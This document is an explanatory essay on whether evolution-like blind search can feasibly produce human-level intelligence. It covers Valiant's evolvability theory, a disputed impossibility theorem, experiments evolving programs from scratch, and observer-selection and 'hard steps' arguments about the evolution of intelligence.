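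With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists, yet the number of generations needed grows only in proportion to n log(n/ε). The sample size in Valiant's proof grows much faster, in proportion to (n/ε)⁶. Leaving out constant factors, 100 variables and an ε of 0.1 would mean 10¹⁸ experiences for each variant. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but a polynomial bound can still be too large to be feasible.

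Parity functions are not evolvable. A parity function outputs yes when an odd number of the variables on its list are yes. A parity rule with only one wrong variable gives the correct response in exactly half of all conditions, so its performance is 0. A rule with an entirely wrong list also scores 0, so selection cannot favor the nearly correct rule. Valiant's more general result covers every way of representing the rules and every feasible kind of mutation.

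Other methods can learn parities easily. A learner that sees individual conditions paired with the right responses can treat each pair as an equation and solve for the list, which for 100 variables takes little more than 100 examples. Evolution fails because combining the results for all conditions into one total destroys the information. Turing had noticed that rewards and punishments give a pupil very little information, and parities are an extreme case.

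The proof uses the computer scientist Michael Kearns's "statistical query" model of learning. The learner gets no individual examples, only approximate answers to queries about what fraction of them have some property. Kearns had proved that no efficient learner of this kind can learn parities. Valiant showed that such a learner can imitate any evolutionary process in his model, so a class that no such learner can learn can't evolve either.

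Vitaly Feldman showed in 2008 that, conversely, some process of mutation and selection can evolve whatever statistical queries can learn, provided the distribution of conditions is fixed. This fails if the process has to work for every distribution. The result extends the evolvable classes well beyond conjunctions, but it relies on a system of mutations built for the purpose, which nature may not provide. Feldman and Valiant wrote in the same year that people are tempted to look for some mystical power in evolution beyond that of learning, and that such attempts had not succeeded.

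All of this concerns a single stage of evolution with one fixed target. Valiant suggested that biological evolution goes through many stages, with the responses that evolve in one stage serving as variables for the next. Circuits of any complexity can arise this way if each new layer is useful when it appears. Even a parity of 100 variables could evolve, if the parity of the first two happened to help the organism, then the parity of the first three, and so on. But the theory doesn't specify the sequence of useful targets, which Valiant attributed to a "serendipitous combination" of the environment and what earlier stages had produced. His theorems don't show whether such a sequence leads to a brain, which depends on biology and past environments.

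### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that learning from data cannot feasibly produce a machine with human-like cognition. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and may use any method, including ones not yet invented. The claim would therefore cover evolutionary search and random guessing as well as gradient descent. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is at best a "decoy", which looks human-like only until someone tests it properly.

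In the formal version, a situation s is a string of n bits and a behaviour is a string of m bits. B is the set of all behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. Dr. Ingenia can draw samples from a distribution 𝒟 of situations and behaviours, and has room for a program of length K at most. The task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A within that length such that

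Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be a human one. Dr. Ingenia only has to produce, with probability δ(n), a program that beats this chance by ε(n). Both δ(n) and ε(n) may be small, as long as they don't shrink faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. If the behaviour is a yes or no and only one answer is human, then when n is 100, a program that is right 51 per cent of the time could be good enough.

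The proof relies on a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of samples, each pairing a string x with a single bit y, and a promise that either some short, fast program predicts y from x perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is intractable, assuming the standard conjecture that NP-hard problems have no efficient randomised solution. Van Rooij and colleagues use this result to argue by contradiction.

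1. Suppose that some efficient method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its samples to M, as if x were a situation and y the human response.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, M will almost certainly find something better than chance in one of the repeats. If no program beats chance, M can't find one. M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is supposed to be impossible, so M can't exist.

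*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the problem is in step 2. M was introduced as a method that learns from human behaviour, but step 2 requires it to learn from samples that may have nothing to do with people. A method could work on human data and fail on these samples. The proof is valid if M must work for every distribution that a fast program can sample from, but it then shows only that no efficient method can learn everything learnable in principle, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

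Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if it worked, would also rule out things machines can already do. Every step still holds if human behaviour is replaced throughout with the correct labels for the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, yet neural networks learned to classify those pictures years ago. By the same reasoning, no machine could learn to tell bright images from dark ones. He compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of that type are hard in general, even though some, such as those in which each condition involves only two variables, are easy.

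One reply is that the theorem allows only distributions that a fast program can sample from. Guerzhoy says the paper and its first author treat this restriction as significant. But the restriction still allows data scrambled by a cryptographic function, which nobody has shown to resemble human conduct.

A more promising reply starts from the generality of human thought, which van Rooij and colleagues emphasise. If people can carry out any algorithm, records of their behaviour would include the results of algorithms that are impossible to learn from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out any algorithm in their heads. They can do much more with pen and paper, but their written steps are also behaviour, and including them in the data might make learning easier. Leaving the steps out makes the problem artificial. For example, nobody could learn to predict messages that people encrypt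 with a secret key missing from the data, and a machine that failed at this would be no less human-like. Repairing the theorem this way would require finding unlearnable behaviour that matters, and Guerzhoy thinks nobody has found any.

He sees two further obstacles. The first is that "human-like" has no mathematical definition, so a mathematician has nothing precise to reduce a hard problem to. The second is that real learners have inductive biases. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet were convolutional, a type whose structure suits natural images. The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a bias that suits every problem, but not one that suits human behaviour. A proof of impossibility would have to show that no such bias is available.

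Van Rooij and colleagues argue that their result fits what people see in practice, where AI systems look impressive at first and then fail more rigorous tests. This is weak support, because the theorem is about beating chance, a much lower standard than those tests set. A language model continues a human text with a plausible word far more often than a random pick from the dictionary would, so by any ordinary reading it beats chance at human-like behaviour. No single success can formally contradict the theorem, which is about how difficulty grows as situations become more complex. But if the theorem described the data people actually use, the language model's success would be very surprising.

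Guerzhoy acknowledges that his objections don't show that learning human behaviour is feasible. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that something can be possible in principle but infeasible in practice. Anyone who says that human-level AI is inevitable needs some reason to believe that a feasible search for it exists.

### How the theorem fits with evolved brains

Evolution produced human brains without having time to try every possibility. If Guerzhoy is right, this does not conflict with the Ingenia theorem, because some distributions can be impossible to learn even if human behaviour is not one of them. Van Rooij and colleagues have more to explain, because they let Dr. Ingenia use any method, including evolution.

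Defenders of the theorem could answer that Dr. Ingenia's task is much harder than what evolution did, because Dr. Ingenia has to match records of human behaviour, a target chosen in advance. Evolution had no such target. Many different animals would have survived well enough, and "human-like" just describes one that did. This distinction seems fair, but it weakens the theorem considerably. An engineer can also give up on matching people and look for any machine that solves problems well, and the theorem doesn't apply to that search.

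Children are a more awkward case, because they do learn to behave like the people around them, and within a few years. But they start with inherited knowledge. Valiant describes an organism's knowledge as what its ancestors learned over billions of years plus what it has learned since conception, and suggests that people who want to build a machine with human-level abilities may have to teach it both. A learner with a suitable inductive bias can therefore pick up human behaviour from a modest amount of experience. Evolution found one such bias, but nobody has proved how long another search would take to find one.

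## Programs evolved in computers from scratch

Programmers have been trying to evolve useful programs since the 1950s, though no theorem states how many trials this takes. Programs evolved without starting from a trained model are nearly always short. The experiments are still useful because several compare selection directly with guessing, or change one condition at a time to see when selection stops working.

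### Friedberg's learning machine

In 1958 R. M. Friedberg published one of the first attempts to evolve computer programs from scratch. That January the Harvard Crimson quoted his argument that if machines are ever to translate languages or practise a profession, people must either reduce these activities to an exact science or, as he tried to do, build machines "that can do things without being told precisely how".

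Friedberg used an IBM 704 to simulate a much simpler computer, which ran programs of 64 instructions. One routine generated a program at random. Another ran it on a small task, such as working out whether two bits were both 1, and recorded success or failure. Each success made the instructions in that program more likely to appear in the same positions in later programs. The machine learned some extremely simple tasks, but it took about a thousand times as long as pure chance would have taken.

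Selection did worse than random guessing here for two reasons. The method credited each instruction separately, although an instruction is rarely useful without the ones around it. It also changed only one instruction at a time, so a failed program's successor was nearly identical and usually failed too. Random guessing draws all 64 instructions afresh, so it doesn't get stuck among similar failures.

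In *A Learning Machine* (1959), Friedberg, Dunham and North tried to improve the method. They compared versions that scored instructions with versions that didn't, and concluded that scoring can help a machine learn. The evidence is weak, because even the improved machine, which was given some useful instructions at the start, was a little slower than chance. They had more success without scoring, when they divided a problem into parts and had the machine solve the parts in order. One estimate from the time was that, without such a division, a task made up of two of these simple tasks would have taken several hundred thousand times as long as one, or perhaps a million computer hours.

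### Genetic programming

The American computer scientist John Koza got much further in the 1990s with genetic programming. It represents each program as a tree of operations, scores it on test cases, and makes new programs mainly by swapping branches between high-scoring ones. Programs often get partial credit, for example when a formula roughly fits some measurements.

Koza called a result "human-competitive" if it matched something people had earned recognition for, such as a patented invention. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes Koza's account of one unusually long run, which took 28.8 days on a machine with 1,000 nodes and produced two patentable inventions. Runs by Koza's group typically took 3.4 days. Koza said the results had become more intricate as computers became faster, and he expected this to continue.

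Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, says that more computing power simply let Koza search more of the space, much as a random search would. This criticism seems unfair, since random guessing gains very little from a faster computer. He argues more convincingly that all the human-competitive results are optimisations, and that none is a case of a computer writing novel software by itself. He also quotes a review by Woodward and Bai, who found that only a small fraction of papers on genetic programming described attempts to evolve programs with loops and memory. The evolved programs they found had at most two nested loops.

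In 2020 Google's AutoML-Zero project evolved programs that learn. The search started with empty programs, altered them using basic mathematical operations, and scored them by how well they learned to classify small images. It rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent. But people had chosen the tasks and divided every program in advance into parts for setting up, predicting and learning.

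### Avida and the value of intermediate steps

Avida is a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processor time. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it to study how complex abilities arise. Each population started as 3,600 copies of a hand-written program with 50 instructions. Fifteen of these did the copying, and the other 35 did nothing.

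A program could earn extra processor time, and so copy itself faster, by computing any of nine logical functions. The hardest was EQU, which compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. The programs had only one logical instruction, "nand", and EQU needs at least five uses of it, coordinated with instructions that move data. The reward doubled with each extra "nand" a function required, so the simplest functions multiplied a program's processor time by 2 and EQU multiplied it by 32.

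The researchers then changed which functions earned a reward and kept everything else the same.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested more programs, averaging 21.5 million different ones compared with 12.2 million for the populations with all nine rewards. EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 sets of rewards in the middle row, so no single intermediate step was essential.

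Lenski and his colleagues also traced a successful line of descent one mutation at a time. In the population they examined most closely, EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change. It depended on 35 instructions, 22 of which the program also needed for simpler functions. The 110th change had destroyed one of the simplest functions and cut the program's fitness by more than half, but when the researchers reversed it, EQU stopped working. The (1+1) algorithm would have discarded the damaged program, but in Avida it survived long enough to produce the descendant that could perform EQU.

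The researchers expected some readers to say that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful steps towards EQU. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps. That is a good answer for biology, but an engineer who wants to evolve a program first has to find a suitable set of easier tasks, and nobody knows what those tasks would be for most useful software.

### Self-copying programs from random code

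Avida's first programs could copy themselves only because someone wrote them to do so. Koza had already noticed that random search can find self-copying programs in Lisp, as *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) showed that such programs can also arise and spread without a fitness function.

The experiment began with a "soup" of 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes, each treated as a program. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. In each round the computer joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran each joined pair and split it in two again. The programs could overwrite themselves and each other, so any program that copied itself over its partner would tend to spread.

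In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup of programs within 16,000 rounds. When the researchers stopped after 128 rounds, self-copiers had taken over in only 3 of 1,000 runs. With no mutations and a fixed pattern of pairings, they took over in about half of the long runs. The researchers concluded that self-copiers arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and one another, rather than from lucky starting strings or mutations.

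Some of the same researchers later revised that conclusion. The original experiment could detect self-copiers only after they had taken over. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a test that can detect a single self-copier, which let them compare the soup with random guessing.

| Method | Programs tested, on average, to find one self-copier |
|---|---|
| Soup of interacting programs | 5,000,000 |
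| Guessing, with every byte value equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Guessing, with the mix of bytes that soups write shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Guessing, with half the bytes being instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps a program start writing at the beginning of its partner, because programs are 64 bytes long. With that small amount of knowledge about the language, guessing needed about one fiftieth as many trials as the soup. A self-copier still needs interaction to spread, but interaction isn't an especially good way of finding one.

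The choice of language matters even more. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried a version of the language Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, and self-copiers took over almost every soup within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the shortest self-copier they could write was 60 bytes long, and none arose after billions of executions, nor did any arise in a variant where 25 bytes were enough. This is what one would expect if the first self-copier arises largely by luck, since longer strings are much less likely to appear by chance.

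### Yampolskiy's case against evolved software

All these programs are tiny compared with the software people use. Yampolskiy argued in 2018 that nobody had evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help. He counted software as non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it.

Yampolskiy's main example is a system called AI Programmer, whose developers said it generated "numerous complete software programs". It needed 5,700 generations to produce a program that printed "hi", and that program also contained stray characters with unmatched brackets. A program to print "I love all humans" took 6,057,200 generations. Dawkins's program matched a longer sentence in 43 generations, but its mutations changed the letters directly, whereas AI Programmer had to find instructions that would print them. Yampolskiy concedes that it may be unfair to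 pick on one paper, but he considers this one highly representative of the field.

He considers six possible explanations for the poor record. He thinks it very unlikely that thousands of researchers have all programmed evolution incorrectly. To those who say the algorithms leave out something important about evolution, he replies that they should specify it and simulate it. He also rejects the idea that simulated environments are too simple, arguing that the internet is complex and full of self-modifying viruses, and that virtual worlds such as Second Life are more complex than the early Earth. The remaining possibilities are that computers are too slow, that software can't be improved in small steps, and that Darwin's theory is wrong or incomplete. He calls the last an extraordinary claim that would require ruling out all the others first.

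Yampolskiy settles on a lack of computing power as the explanation, mainly because natural evolution is estimated to have used far more computation than any computer can provide. But his conclusion also gives a different explanation, that the space of working programs is "very large" and discrete, so hill climbing fails. Faster computers will help if searches have only been too short, but they will hardly help if there is no path of small improvements to follow, because the search is then reduced to guessing.

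Yampolskiy challenged researchers to prove him wrong with an experiment. People have since evolved software by having language models propose the changes, but such changes are no longer blind variation. He had expected something similar, as he thought general AI might one day make genetic programming work by supplying an intelligent fitness function.

### Search without a fixed goal

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, was much more hopeful. In *AI-GAs* (2019), he proposed building an "AI-generating algorithm", which would start out simple and learn by itself how to produce general AI. It would have to design the structure of neural networks, invent their learning algorithms, and generate the environments they learn in. Clune considered generating environments the hardest and least studied of the three.

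He gave two main reasons for optimism. In computer vision and other fields, learned systems had repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones. Natural evolution had also produced the human mind from very simple beginnings, so the approach has worked at least once. He agreed that evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation", and hoped that researchers could find out what made it succeed and reproduce that with less computation. He thought this path was more likely than the usual one to reach general AI first, but said he was highly uncertain.

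New environments matter because a search with a fixed goal can stop making progress. If the goal is hard, early candidates may get no credit for being on the right track, and if it's easy, the search has nothing left to do once it succeeds. Researchers call a search "open-ended" if it keeps producing new and more complex things.

At a 2021 workshop summarised in *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021), Kenneth Stanley, who led a team at OpenAI, described a small example in which he evolved mazes together with programs that solve them. A solver could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one solver got through it. Stanley also limited how many solvers could reproduce by solving the same maze, so they couldn't all settle on the easiest. The mazes and the solvers both became more complex and more varied, although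 nobody had specified a final maze. But Stanley pointed out that this process only creates mazes, however varied they become.

Even without a set goal, evolution can stop producing better programs if the environment stays the same. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, evolved small neural networks that played Atari games and got no reward for points. Networks that survived longer had more chances to reproduce. In Pong, where losing a point meant death, the networks found a paddle position from which the ball bounced back and forth for ever. In Space Invaders, they shot every alien but one, which kept the game going because it ends when the last alien dies. Schmidgall and Hays call such solutions creative, and they are, but once a network can survive for ever, selection for survival no longer favours better play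 at Pong.

### Too few trials or too few steps

The most direct test of these explanations is *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026), a successor to "Computational Life". The researchers started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor. They divided the programs among 32 niches and gave each niche a polynomial to calculate, such as n² + n. A program that gave the right answer for three random inputs was more likely to interact with another program, but it still had to copy itself because the system did no copying.

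Self-copying and calculation evolved together. The first successful self-copiers used all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Later self-copiers needed only a few bytes to copy themselves, which left room for arithmetic. Some went on to calculate cubic polynomials, even though the Z80 has no multiplication instruction.

This worked only if niches exchanged some programs. When 5 per cent of pairings were with a program drawn from the whole population, solutions to easy polynomials spread to other niches and became the starting point for solving harder ones. Without exchange, no solutions evolved beyond those for first-order polynomials, such as 2n. Too much exchange also made solutions to the harder polynomials less likely to evolve.

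Cicala and colleagues then gave each task its own population, as large as all 32 niches combined. These populations solved at most 15 of the tasks, all among the simplest. In Avida, too, the populations rewarded only for EQU tested more programs and still failed. In both experiments, the populations that failed had at least as many trials as those that succeeded, so a lack of computing power can't explain the difference. Neither experiment shows that a vastly longer search would fail, and Rudolph's theorems suggest that many such searches would eventually succeed.

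Programs in both systems evolved in small steps, provided that simpler abilities were useful, which also counts against the idea that software can't evolve this way. The steps depend on the language and the tasks, and some kinds of partial credit don't help. Cicala and colleagues scored programs by how close their answers were to the correct numbers, and it made no significant difference. A likely reason is that a program one instruction away from calculating a cubic can still give answers that are far from correct.

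The best-supported explanation, which Yampolskiy rejected, is that the environments have been inadequate. He was right that complicated environments are easy to find, but they don't necessarily reward a half-finished ability. His example of computer viruses is also a poor one because, as Lenski and colleagues note, viruses need direct intervention to mutate and evolve. Darwin's theory need not be wrong, since mutation and selection built complex functions whenever the intermediate steps were rewarded.

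Yampolskiy's claim about the record is harder to dispute, though his definition is a little odd. An average programmer might well need an hour to fit a self-copier and a cubic polynomial into 32 bytes of Z80 code, so some of these programs could count as non-trivial by that definition. They are still nothing like the software he had in mind. Self-copying did not make the search better at solving tasks. The system solved more of the hard polynomials when Cicala and colleagues built copying into it instead.

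People also find it difficult to choose the intermediate steps. When Cicala and colleagues trained the whole population on one task at a time, the sensible-looking order n, n², n³ and so on worked poorly. An order starting with 2n, n² + n and 2n² + n did markedly better on quadratics and cubics. They derived this order by tracing which niches had passed programs to which. This supports Clune's view that a search can find a better sequence of tasks than a person would. But the search found this sequence among 32 polynomials that people had supplied, and neither these niches nor Stanley's mazes ever produced a new kind of task.

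## Whether natural evolution shows that blind search can produce intelligence

Natural evolution is a far more encouraging example than any of these experiments, because it produced human beings without a designer. In 1976, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared it to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and Moravec wrote that evolved intelligence should likewise give us "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order" (quoted in Shulman and Bostrom, 2012, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*).

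The comparison shows that intelligence is possible. To conclude that blind search would produce it in "short order", one also has to know how likely evolution was to succeed and how much searching it did.

### The argument and its premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the argument like this:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
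2. If evolution did that, then we can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.
3. So we probably will, unless a disaster or a decision not to build it gets in the way.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries. The second premise rests on the idea that evolution works without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do the same thing much faster. He thought this made at least a prima facie case. He also listed possible objections, including that evolution might have needed "an enormous amount of luck".

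Shulman and Bostrom turn that possibility into a separate premise. For the argument to work, evolving intelligence must have been "non-hard", meaning that a planet with life didn't need extraordinary luck to produce it. They then distinguish two ways of arguing from evolution to what engineers can do. In the argument from problem difficulty, a task that blind evolution could manage can't be extremely difficult for engineers, whatever method they use. In the argument from evolutionary algorithms, engineers will repeat the process, because they will soon have computers fast enough to match the selection in our past.

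The first version relies on engineers being better searchers than evolution. Shulman's talk slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for modern people. If people can generally search faster than evolution, then a problem is at most as hard for them as it was for evolution. But the speed-up may vary a great deal from one problem to another. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that confidence in engineers needs its own evidence, and that someone with enough of that confidence doesn't need the evolutionary argument, since they would expect engineers to succeed even at things evolution could hardly ever do.

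### Luck that every observer would have had

Shulman and Bostrom compare two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, intelligence evolves on most planets that have life, while in Hard Intelligence it evolves on one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both scenarios, every civilisation that looks into its own origins will find that evolution produced intelligence, because nobody exists to look on the planets where it failed. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

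*Observer selection effects*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists some of the coincidences that our existence may have depended on, including an unusually stable star, a moon that steadies the planet, a nearby giant planet that deflects comets and the extremely unlikely chemistry that produced the first cells. Every intelligent species could list such coincidences in its own past, however rare intelligent species were.

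Shulman's slides contrast intelligence with sonar. Bats and dolphins have sonar, and we can reasonably conclude that it isn't extremely hard to evolve, because if it were, we would expect to live on a planet without it. The same reasoning doesn't work for intelligence, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet without it.

Evolution on Earth wasn't random guessing. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. Even 10⁴⁰ random guesses could be expected to hit a particular DNA sequence only if it were no longer than about 66 letters, and genomes are vastly longer than that. So cumulative selection must account for most of what evolution produced. Evolution may still have depended on a few steps that selection couldn't help with, and if many planets have life, a few would have got through those steps by luck.

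### Two ways to reason about being an observer

Philosophers disagree about what a person may conclude from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main positions with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You are one of these people, and you know the set-up. How likely is heads before you know your room number, and how likely is heads once you learn that your number is between 1 and 10?

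According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some set of observers, called the reference class, which here is everyone God creates. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, because either way everyone in the class is in your position. You were certain to get one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had a 1 in 100 chance if it landed tails. Seeing a number from one to ten therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails.

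The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses under which more observers exist. You multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the number of people who would be in your situation if it were true. Before you see your number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Once you see a low number, the two are equally likely, because ten people would see a low number in either case.

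| What you know | Probability of heads, self-sampling | Probability of heads, self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Only that you exist | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| Your room is one of the first ten | 100/101 | 1/2 |

In the evolutionary case, heads corresponds to a universe where intelligence is hard to evolve and few civilisations exist, and tails to one where it is easy and there are many. Under self-sampling, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence is no evidence about which universe we are in, so the evolutionary argument needs other evidence. Under self-indication, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve. In Shulman and Bostrom's scenarios, it multiplies the odds in favour of easy evolution by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if all the biological evidence made it a trillion trillion times as likely that intelligence is hard to evolve, someone who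 accepts self-indication should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is easy.

Facts about our particular situation can be evidence in the other direction, as the low room number is. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, fewer civilisations would find themselves on a planet as old as ours. And if it were common, some older civilisation might already have colonised the Earth or become visible. Robin Hanson, an American economist, calls whatever prevents most planets from producing civilisations that spread through space the "Great Filter". Self-indication makes it more likely that the filter comes after intelligence evolves, since there would then be many civilisations like ours that never spread. It also makes it much more likely that we live in a computer simulation, if advanced civilisations can run enormous numbers of them. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that Hard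 Intelligence remains unlikely despite all this, although intelligence could be somewhat rarer than once per solar system.

Many people will find it suspicious that anyone can learn so much about biology without biological evidence. Self-indication also implies that if you give any probability above zero to the universe containing infinitely many observers like you, you must become certain that it does, which is even harder to accept. The weakness of self-sampling is that its answer depends on the reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one. In the coin toss, for example, a low number would not favour heads at all if the class contained only people who already knew they were in the first ten rooms.

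Shulman and Bostrom treat the dispute as unresolved. People who accept the self-indication assumption can regard the premise about luck as settled, but everyone else has to look at what happened on Earth for evidence.

### Intelligence in other animals

The selection effect guarantees that we will find at least one occurrence of each innovation that led to us, but not a second occurrence or one in another lineage. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, is therefore evidence that the ability is not very hard to evolve.

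The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose common ancestor with humans lived about 300 million years ago, hide food and deceive one another to protect it. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from our line about 100 million years ago, also use tools and can recognise themselves in mirrors.

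These cases count against the idea that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals. Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons for not taking them further:

- An octopus brain might work in a way that can't be extended to human-level intelligence, just as a chess program can beat any human and still be useless for most other tasks.
- All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and may have inherited something less visible too. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all of them use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.
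- The animals also share a planet, so they may share its luck. If the impact that killed off most of the dinosaurs also made room for bigger brains, then crows and elephants benefited from the same accident as we did.
- No other living species has human-level intelligence, so the last stretch might still be the improbable one.

No other species has reached our level, but this isn't strong evidence that doing so is hard, because the first species to develop advanced technology may well wipe out its rivals or occupy the niche they would have evolved to fill. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) mentions the debate over whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. If they did, the Earth recently had two species with something like human intelligence, though they were so closely related that they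 hardly count as independent successes.

### Carter's hard steps

The timing of human evolution provides a second kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans had taken roughly half of the Sun's expected lifetime to appear. If intelligence typically evolved in much less time than stars last, it should have appeared when the Earth was young. If it typically took about as long as stars last, that would be an odd coincidence, because Carter saw no reason why the speed of evolution should match the lifetime of a star. But if it typically takes far longer, then on nearly all planets the star dies before intelligence evolves, and the few exceptions are due to luck, with observers often appearing fairly late. Carter chose this last explanation and concluded that intelligent life is rare.

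He supposed that the luck was concentrated in a few "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than the whole period available. The chance that such a step happens within time t is roughly proportional to t, and the chance that n of them happen in a row within that time is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that complete all n steps before a deadline T, the share that finish by time t is therefore (t/T)ⁿ.

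Carter took T to be 10 billion years, which puts our appearance near the halfway point. The share of successful planets that finish by then is a half with one step, a quarter with two and an eighth with three, so he thought there had been only one or two. Later researchers estimated that the Earth will stay habitable for only about another 1.1 billion years. That makes T about 5.5 billion years, and we appeared 80 per cent of the way through. Seven steps would give 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, as Hanson found. A share that large hardly rules out seven steps, or even ten. A hundred steps, however, would give about 2 in 10 billion.

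Hanson showed that the hardest step needn't have taken the longest. In his example, people try to pick five locks by trial and error, with average times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Each person has one hour for all five, and we hear only about those who succeed. In the successful attempts, the three hardest locks each take roughly a quarter of an hour. The same would be true of a lock that took a million years on average. We can therefore learn something from the dates of hard steps about how many there were, but almost nothing about how hard each one was.

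The timing of the steps matters a great deal for AI, because an engineer doesn't have to reinvent cells before starting on intelligence. If there were seven hard steps and the last was the arrival of human intelligence, the chance that any of the other six fell within the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is below 1 per cent. So there was probably at most one hard step in that period. But even one could be a serious obstacle. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, an online essay, suggests that a chimpanzee-like ancestor acquired, by luck, a mental component too complex for any feasible search to find, and that ordinary selection then quickly adapted the rest of the brain to it. Engineers would have to copy the component from human brains because they couldn't discover it themselves. The essay's author later called its treatment of observation selection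 effects "unforgivably oversimplified", but such a step is consistent with Carter's model.

### The case against hard steps

Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They examine five popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, animals with many cells, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which people usually take as a sign that it was improbable. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations.

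One explanation is that the step happened several times but the other lineages left no trace. More than a billion years ago, the ancestors of plants acquired their light-harvesting structures by absorbing bacteria. Biologists long thought this event was unique, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three species of this kind are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would recognise them as a second case. The other explanation is that the first lineage to succeed prevents others from succeeding, by taking the available resources or changing the environment. For example, life may have prevented a second origin of life by filling the atmosphere with oxygen.

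They also have an answer to Carter's question about why we arrived so late. Carter wrote that it was hard to think of a reason for such a delay, but geologists can think of several, including a lack of oxygen. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere didn't reliably reach that until about 400 million years ago. Open fires need nearly 88 per cent. If conditions ruled out human beings for the first 91 per cent of the Earth's history, our late arrival doesn't require any improbable steps.

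Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He accepts that any particular step might have had to wait for the right conditions. But he argues that the great changes in the history of life are roughly evenly spaced, with gaps similar to the time the Earth has left. Carter's model predicts this pattern, which would be a coincidence if every step had simply waited for the right conditions. Hanson adds that if planets like ours regularly produce civilisations, something extremely improbable must lie between our present stage and visible expansion into space, because the universe looks empty.

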